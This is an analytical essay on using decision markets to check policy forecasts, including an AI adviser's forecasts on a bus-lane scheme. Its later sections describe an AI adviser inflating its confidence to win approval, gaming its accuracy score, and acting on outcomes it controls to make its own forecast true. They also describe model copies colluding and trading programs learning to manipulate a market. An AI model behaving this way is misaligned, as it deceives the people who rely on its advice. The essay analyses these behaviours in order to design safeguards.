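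In a hypothetical example, a national transport fund receives 1,000 proposals from different towns for bus lanes, junctions and crossings. The fund's usual panel studies each application, then publishes its recommendation and evidence. A decision market opens afterwards and closes at an announced time. The fund normally follows the shared recommendation when the panel and the market agree, and flips a coin to decide which advice to follow when they disagree. Two years later, inspectors who don't know how the coin fell measure the time that travellers saved, convert it to money and subtract the cost of the scheme. They do the same for rejected proposals, where the cost is zero.

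Because a coin flip decided whether the fund followed the market or the panel in disputed cases, the two groups of cases should be similar. Any difference in their average results beyond what chance would produce is then due to the choice of procedure. The comparison can omit cases where the market and the panel agreed, since both procedures would have led to the same decision.

The panel has to go first so that it can't copy the market's prices and so that traders can take its evidence into account, which limits decision selection bias. The trial therefore tests whether a market improves on a panel whose work traders can see, which is what an organisation thinking of adding a market needs to know. This order also avoids a dispute like the one at Optimism over who had which information.

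Traders have an incentive to lie, because a trader who changes the market's recommendation can turn an agreed case into a disputed one and so change the chance that her bet will stand. To remove this incentive, the fund should reverse a random 5% of the agreed decisions and divide each payment by the probability with which it chose the option it carried out. If about 800 cases are agreed, it would reverse 40. The reversals will cost something, but they also let the fund compare the price gaps with the measured effects, including for proposals that nobody would otherwise have tried.

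The trial should include a cheap poll, because a survey did almost as well as the market in the replication study. The fund could pay the same traders a flat fee for their estimates before trading opens, and add the poll's recommendation to the draw whenever the three recommendations differ. The inspectors should also record outcomes that the contracts leave out, such as accidents and complaints from shopkeepers. Otherwise the market would appear to have won even if its recommendations shortened journeys at the expense of everything else.

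The main obstacle is the number of decisions needed. Suppose results vary from one scheme to another with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the panel and market disagree on a fifth of the proposals. Leaving the poll aside, 1,000 proposals would then supply 200 disputed cases, 100 for each procedure. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of $400,000 in the disputed cases. This advantage averages $80,000 per proposal across all 1,000, so the market would be worth running if it cost less than that per proposal. Detecting an advantage half as large would take four times as many decisions.

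At the same rate, the 62 decisions that Galaxy counted at MetaDAO would include about 12 disputed cases. With six on each side, the trial could reliably detect an advantage for the market only if it were at least about $1.6 million per disputed case. One city or crypto project is therefore too small to run this test, but several could run it together if they first agreed on the same rules and outcome measure.

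## Using a decision market to check policy advice from an AI

AI companies already sell forecasts to policymakers. Mantic, a British startup, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a product that forecasts an outcome under any condition the customer supplies. A council could therefore get both its bus-lane scheme and an estimate of the scheme's benefits from an AI system. No published trial seems to have used a decision market to check advice like this, so the procedure below is a proposal, although researchers have tried some of its parts separately.

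### From a recommendation to a price

Suppose the AI's report says that bus lanes will make commuting faster and more reliable. Traders can't bet on that claim, so the council matches its question to its contracts and asks the AI for the chance of a short commute if it adopts the lanes and the chance if it doesn't. The AI answers 70% and 55%, a claimed gain of 15 percentage points.

The council then lists the options. If the market compares only the AI's scheme with the status quo, it can't show that something else would work better, so at least one alternative should come from someone who hasn't seen the AI's proposal. Here a bus users' group suggests retiming the traffic lights. Adding this third option ties up no extra money, because each deposited dollar covers every branch, but it requires traders who understand traffic lights. Say the prices settle at 0.62 for the lanes, 0.58 for the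 lights and 0.55 for neither. If the lights had reached 0.64, the AI would have been wrong to recommend the lanes, even though they would still have beaten the status quo.

The AI's two figures should stay sealed while these prices form. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a test of AI forecasters that seals forecasts with cryptography. Before a deadline, each program publishes a code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number. It later reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. An adviser therefore can't change its figures after seeing the prices, and the council gets prices that the figures haven't influenced. After a week, the council publishes the AI's figures and reasoning and lets trading continue. If the price gap then rises from 7 to 12 points, traders found something persuasive in the report. If it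 stays at 7, traders have either rejected the argument or paid no attention to it.

Before any of this, the council should write down the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the lanes. If 5 points is enough, both estimates support the scheme and the council doesn't need to know which is right. If it takes 10, the decision depends on which estimate is right. Officials who set the figure afterwards could choose one that suits the forecast they prefer.

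The last step is to keep score by recording, for each decision, the AI's forecast, the closing price and, eventually, the outcome in the branch the council chose. If the AI regularly forecasts 70% when the true chance is 62%, the council needs roughly 280 settled forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the error. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 to show that a forecaster beats the market's Brier score by 0.02, and about four times as many for an advantage half that size. No city makes that many decisions about bus lanes, so cities that use the same AI could pool their records, but its developer might replace the model before the first commute survey results arrive.

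### Why the AI's figure and the market's might differ

The council should compare the AI's and the market's estimates for each branch before it compares the gaps between branches. Here both estimates are 55% without the lanes, so the disagreement is about what the lanes would do. If the AI had estimated 62% and 47%, the disagreement would be about how traffic will develop if the council does nothing, and more research on bus lanes wouldn't resolve it.

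The AI and the market may also disagree less than they appear to. If each price could be off by 4 points, the true gap could be as large as the 15 points the AI claimed. Anyone checking the AI's advice therefore needs to examine the market as well.

| Possible explanation | What the council can do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is overconfident | Ask it to forecast bus-lane schemes elsewhere whose results appeared after its training ended | Its claimed gains regularly exceed the measured ones |
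| The market is thin | Raise the subsidy and pay two engineers to study the scheme | The price moves towards 70 cents |
| The price contains decision selection bias | Ask the AI what follows a yes vote, and separately what the lanes would do whatever led to the vote | It gives about 62% for one and 70% for the other |
| One side has private knowledge | Publish the documents the AI used, and show the AI the traders' reasons | The price rises, or the AI's estimate falls |

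If the market maker's liquidity setting, *b*, were $10,000, a trader convinced that the AI was right could spend $2,364 to push the if-adopted price from 62 to 70 cents, and would expect to earn about $140 if adoption were certain. That is a small reward for an afternoon's work, so a price that stays at 62 cents is weak evidence against the AI. With *b* at $100,000, the expected profit from the same correction would be about $1,400, and an unchanged price would be stronger evidence.

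The test for selection bias relies on an AI's ability to forecast the effect of the bus lanes themselves, whereas traders can only bet on what follows a yes vote. Suppose the AI gives 62% after a yes vote and 70% for the lanes themselves, perhaps because it predicts that councils vote for bus lanes when traffic is already getting worse. It then agrees with the traders about what follows a yes vote. It may be wrong about how councils behave, but the council now knows to investigate that.

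Either side may have private knowledge. The AI may have read a confidential traffic survey, or staff at the bus company may know that it is 40 drivers short. If several of these explanations are true at once, each test will account for only part of the 8 points.

### What such a check can and can't catch

The check is best at catching exaggerated benefits, because anyone who thinks 70% is too high can profit by selling. It can also bring in facts that aren't in any document. A depot manager who knows about the missing drivers has a reason to trade, if the rules let him, but an AI system can read every published study of bus lanes without learning about them.

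But the price reflects only commutes in 2028, not lost deliveries or offices that leave the city centre in 2032. Prices also can't show whether an unlisted option, such as road pricing, would have worked better. These gaps matter more when an AI writes the proposals, because it can compare thousands of variants against the exact wording of the contract. Some of the variants with the best forecasts will do well only because of what the contract leaves out.

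A bad argument can also pass if its forecast happens to be right. Suppose the AI says that commutes will shorten because drivers will switch to buses. Nobody switches, but the workmen who paint the lanes also repair several badly designed junctions, and traffic flows better. The survey shows that the market's forecast was correct, so the city builds lanes in suburbs where the junctions were already fine. The council could guard against this by asking for each step of the argument as a separate forecast, such as a 10% rise in bus passengers, and opening a small market on each.

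### How AI forecasters compare with people and prices

How seriously to take a disagreement between the market and the AI depends on how well each forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuously updated test called ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a program that searches for news. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline from two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn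 2026.

A harder test is whether anyone improves on the market. For about half the questions, ForecastBench gives entrants a recent price from a forecasting site. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than that price. After correcting for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have scored significantly better if it had been the only entry tested.

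Another result in the same analysis is more worrying for a bus-lane market, which has no price until people trade. Without a market price in their instructions, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5, where answering 50% every time would earn 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have earned 70.9. These baselines lack the search tools that specialised systems use, so their scores probably understate how well a good AI forecaster could do without a price.

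Direct contests between AI and human forecasters are closer. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

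Trading results are mixed. FutureSearch's $100,000 account on Kalshi had grown by 6% since June, according to Hindustan Times, and a developer at Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how the average bot performs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Trading profits also depend on timing and bet size, so a decent forecaster can lose money.

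The best AI systems now seem about as accurate as very good human forecasters on public questions that settle within months, and both find it hard to beat a heavily traded market. The council therefore has no general reason to trust either the AI's 70% or the market's 62% over the other, especially when the market is small.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

Almost all of these questions are about what will happen, but the council wants to know what difference the lanes would make. There is much less evidence on questions of that kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement,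 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test.

For causal questions they suggested combining many conditional forecasts. In the rail-grant example, averaging the forecasts with and without the grant (76% and 41%) gives 58.5% for both options, which removes the false 7-point gap. Ten yes-or-no background facts would produce 1,024 combinations for each option. People would find forecasting them all tedious, but a program can do it with a little more computing time. The program still has to include the right facts. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

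Such a study is difficult in the real world because we only see the outcome of the option that was chosen. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoided the problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. AI models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast later events. The researchers then copied the saved game, changed one thing and played on, so the outcome was known both with and without the change. In two pilots, they switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models had a positive average "intervention gain", the study's measure of how well they responded to the change. A dummy condition barely affected the one model that received it, so the conditional wording alone doesn't explain the response.

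Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations, and ten human participants were too few to compare the models with people. Their results on ordinary questions also suggest caution about distant outcomes, because the models' errors on numerical questions were almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. In a companion analysis, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), about half of the treasuries 180 to 210 turns ahead fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only 10% should have. A council that received a range from such a forecaster would think the future much more certain than it was. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, warns that good results in the game don't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

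*No Note Is an Island* (2026) comes closer to real policy. It gave language models and 12 people the same 40 questions about five changes to a fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They had to say whether each change would raise activity, lower it or leave it within 20% of what would otherwise have happened. The correct answers are themselves estimates from a statistical model of the period before each change. Because the 40 questions cover only five changes, they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

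Randomised experiments measure causal effects more directly. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues whose title states that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. This is encouraging, but an experiment usually tests one small change under controlled conditions, while a bus-lane scheme alters a whole city's traffic for years. Commuting times are also a numerical series, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no established advantage for language models over specialised statistical models in extending such series. The city's old traffic model may therefore forecast commuting times better than a language model would.

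### Who would trade

A bus-lane market needs people who know the roads, and a few dozen dollars won't interest most of them. Automated forecasters can make such small rewards worth pursuing. By the earlier rule of thumb, a market needs about $29,000 of liquidity to make correcting a 7-cent error worthwhile for an engineer who wants $2,000, but less than $300 for a program that can research the question for $20. The program would be worth running even for the $30 that a trader could expect from a correction when adoption had a 30% chance.

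Programs can also do research that nobody would pay a person to do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system once read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single tournament question. He also finds that such systems sometimes misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

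Cheap research mostly improves the use of public information, so it won't reveal that the bus company is short of drivers. It may also make people who know such things less willing to trade. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket, leaving ordinary traders little chance of a profit. If those traders leave, the council will have to pay for better forecasts itself, because their losses will no longer fund them.

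*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated a decision market in which programs made forecasts about two urns. Each program saw a private sample of balls, adjusted the forecasts it received from the previous program, and learned only from its own score. Under a randomised decision rule with payments weighted for unlikely choices, the programs soon learned to report accurately, and together they did as well as a single program with all the information. When the market instead picked the urn with the better forecast, the programs learned to manipulate it without being programmed to, though the choices were often still good. The council should therefore expect automated traders to discover a flaw in its payment rule by trial and error.

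### When the traders and the adviser share a model

If the trading programs run on the same language model as the adviser, they may repeat the adviser's mistakes and push the price gap to 15 points, which the council would see as confirmation. Suppose the council initially gives the AI's claim a 50% chance of being right. An independent market might agree with a correct claim 80% of the time and with a wrong one 20% of the time, so its agreement would raise the council's confidence to 80%. If the traders share the adviser's errors, they might still agree with a correct claim 80% of the time but with a wrong one 70% of the time, so their agreement should raise confidence only to 53%.

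Nobody seems to have measured how often AI advisers and AI traders make the same mistake about a policy. The closest evidence is Dominus's finding that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with market prices. He cautions that this doesn't prove the forecasts were copied from the market. But if traders do take their estimates from the price, a wrong price can persist, as it did on Manifold.

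People and machines can also make the same errors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human forecasters and the best AIs have both underestimated AI progress year after year. The blog counts among these failures their summer 2026 forecast, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. Some of the experts it consulted blame one long run of correlated bad luck rather than a flaw in the method. Either way, a second opinion from forecasters who start from the same historical averages would have been falsely reassuring.

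The exchange could require operators of automated accounts to disclose which model they use, and publish each model's share of the trading. This would be hard to enforce, and different models may still give similar estimates because rival companies train them on much of the same text. A simpler precaution is to ask the most popular models for estimates before the market opens. If they all estimate 70%, a price of 70 cents gives the council almost no new information, but a price of 62 cents means that somebody was willing to bet against them.

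Copies of one model might also collude, even without exchanging messages, since each can predict what the others will do. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation doesn't test this, because its programs learned separately from separate rewards. An exchange that limits how much any one trader can stake would have to treat all the copies one owner controls as a single trader.

### An adviser that wants a yes

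The company that sells the AI may also want the council to agree with its advice, and could trade in the bus-lane market to make the market appear to confirm it. If the market's 62% was right, pushing the if-adopted price to 70 cents would lose the company only $146 on average, which is little to spend on advertising for a firm that hopes to advise hundreds of cities. The company could also buy before publishing a favourable report and sell afterwards. The exchange should bar the AI and its owner from trading, for the same reason it bars councillors.

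An AI can have a stake without owning anything. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model may learn to give advice that people accept. Lovén and colleagues show that accuracy scores don't remove the problem. In their model, a program's true chance of success is *p*, it reports *r*, and a higher report makes approval more likely. The program's expected reward is

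−*w*_C × (*r* − *p*)² + *w*_A × (chance of approval) × (value of the task)

where *w*_C is the weight on accuracy and *w*_A the weight on approval. If the chance of approval equals *r* and the task is worth 1, the best report is *p* + *w*_A/(2*w*_C). A program that values accuracy five times as much as approval will therefore exaggerate by 10 points.

A fixed threshold can be worse because small exaggerations barely lower the AI's accuracy score. Suppose the AI's honest estimate is 62% and the council approves only schemes with at least a 70% chance. Overstating the chance by 8 points lowers the AI's expected score by 0.08², or 0.0064, so the AI gains by exaggerating even if approval counts for only 1% as much as accuracy. Lovén and colleagues also had language models from three families generate several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The selected answers showed inflated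 confidence, as predicted. Detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many settled forecasts.

One of their remedies is to separate the roles, so that whoever estimates a plan's chances gains nothing from its approval. A decision market does this if its traders have no stake in the bus lanes. A second AI that has no information about whose proposal it is assessing also does this, and costs much less.

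A forecast may also change the outcome. Suppose the council publishes the AI's figure and residents who believe the lanes will work start taking the bus. If the AI reports *r*, the chance of a short commute becomes 0.30 + 0.5*r*. The only report that matches the resulting chance is 60%, because 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60. Yet an adviser paid by the Brier score does best by reporting 100%. The true chance is then 80%, and the expected penalty is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate report, because the outcome has become easier to predict. With a weaker influence, say 0.54 + 0.1*r*, the best report is about 61%, close to the accurate 60%.

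Ordinary traders handle this case better. In the example with the stronger influence, the chance of winning exceeds the price whenever the price is below 60 cents, so people buy, and above 60 cents they sell. This fails if one trader is large enough to move the price and public opinion together. It also doesn't protect against an adviser that can affect the outcome directly. If the same AI controls the city's traffic lights, it could favour commuters at everyone else's expense once the lanes are built. Its forecast would then come true, and traders would have been right to believe it. Whoever advises on the scheme should therefore have no control over the lights or the survey.

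### Cheaper ways to check the same advice

A council can ask several AI models before it opens a market. Each should get the same documents and the same two questions, but not the adviser's answer. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and an online crowd in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It also included the AIs' reasons. Unlike a price, such reasons show the council which assumption to dispute. Again, the models may share an error.

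The council can also test whether the adviser's forecasts are consistent. If the chance of adoption is 50%, forecasts of 70% with the lanes and 55% without them imply an overall chance of 62.5%. An AI that answers 50% when asked about commutes in 2028 without mention of the lanes has contradicted itself, because the overall chance can't be lower than both conditional ones. Researchers have published checks of this kind for language models, and Lee and colleagues propose applying them to forecasts under several hypothetical changes. These checks catch only careless errors, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong. The same limit applies to FutureSearch's method of forecasting both cases together to keep them consistent.

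A paid panel costs more. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. But the council can ask a panel directly about the effect of the lanes, without refunds or a payment rule that depends on the vote. Panels can also beat busy markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its own team a Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. About two fifths of the difference came from Iowa, where the panel gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. The company was grading its own product on one night's results, so this shows that a panel can compete with a market but not that it usually wins.

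Only a pilot study, such as the staggered scheme on 20 roads, measures the lanes' effects on the city's own streets, and its results take a year or two.

| Check | Already tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Several AI models | Published beside experts' forecasts of political events | As a routine check on a city's AI adviser |
| Consistency tests | On language models' forecasts | On forecasts of one outcome under several imagined changes |
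| Paid panel | Scored on elections and other public events | Scored against an AI's claims about a local policy |
| Pilot study | Randomised policy trials in several countries | Set up to test an AI's stated forecast |
| Decision market | Choosing experiments, grants and crypto budgets | As a check on an AI's policy advice |

For a single bus-lane scheme, the council should start with the consistency tests and the other models, which take an afternoon. If every estimate of the gain is above what the council needs, it can spend its remaining money on a pilot. If the estimates conflict, a panel of local engineers and experienced forecasters is probably the best value. A market is worth its subsidy when people the council can't identify, such as the depot manager, know the missing facts, or when the same AI advises on so many schemes that the council can use the same rules and traders again.
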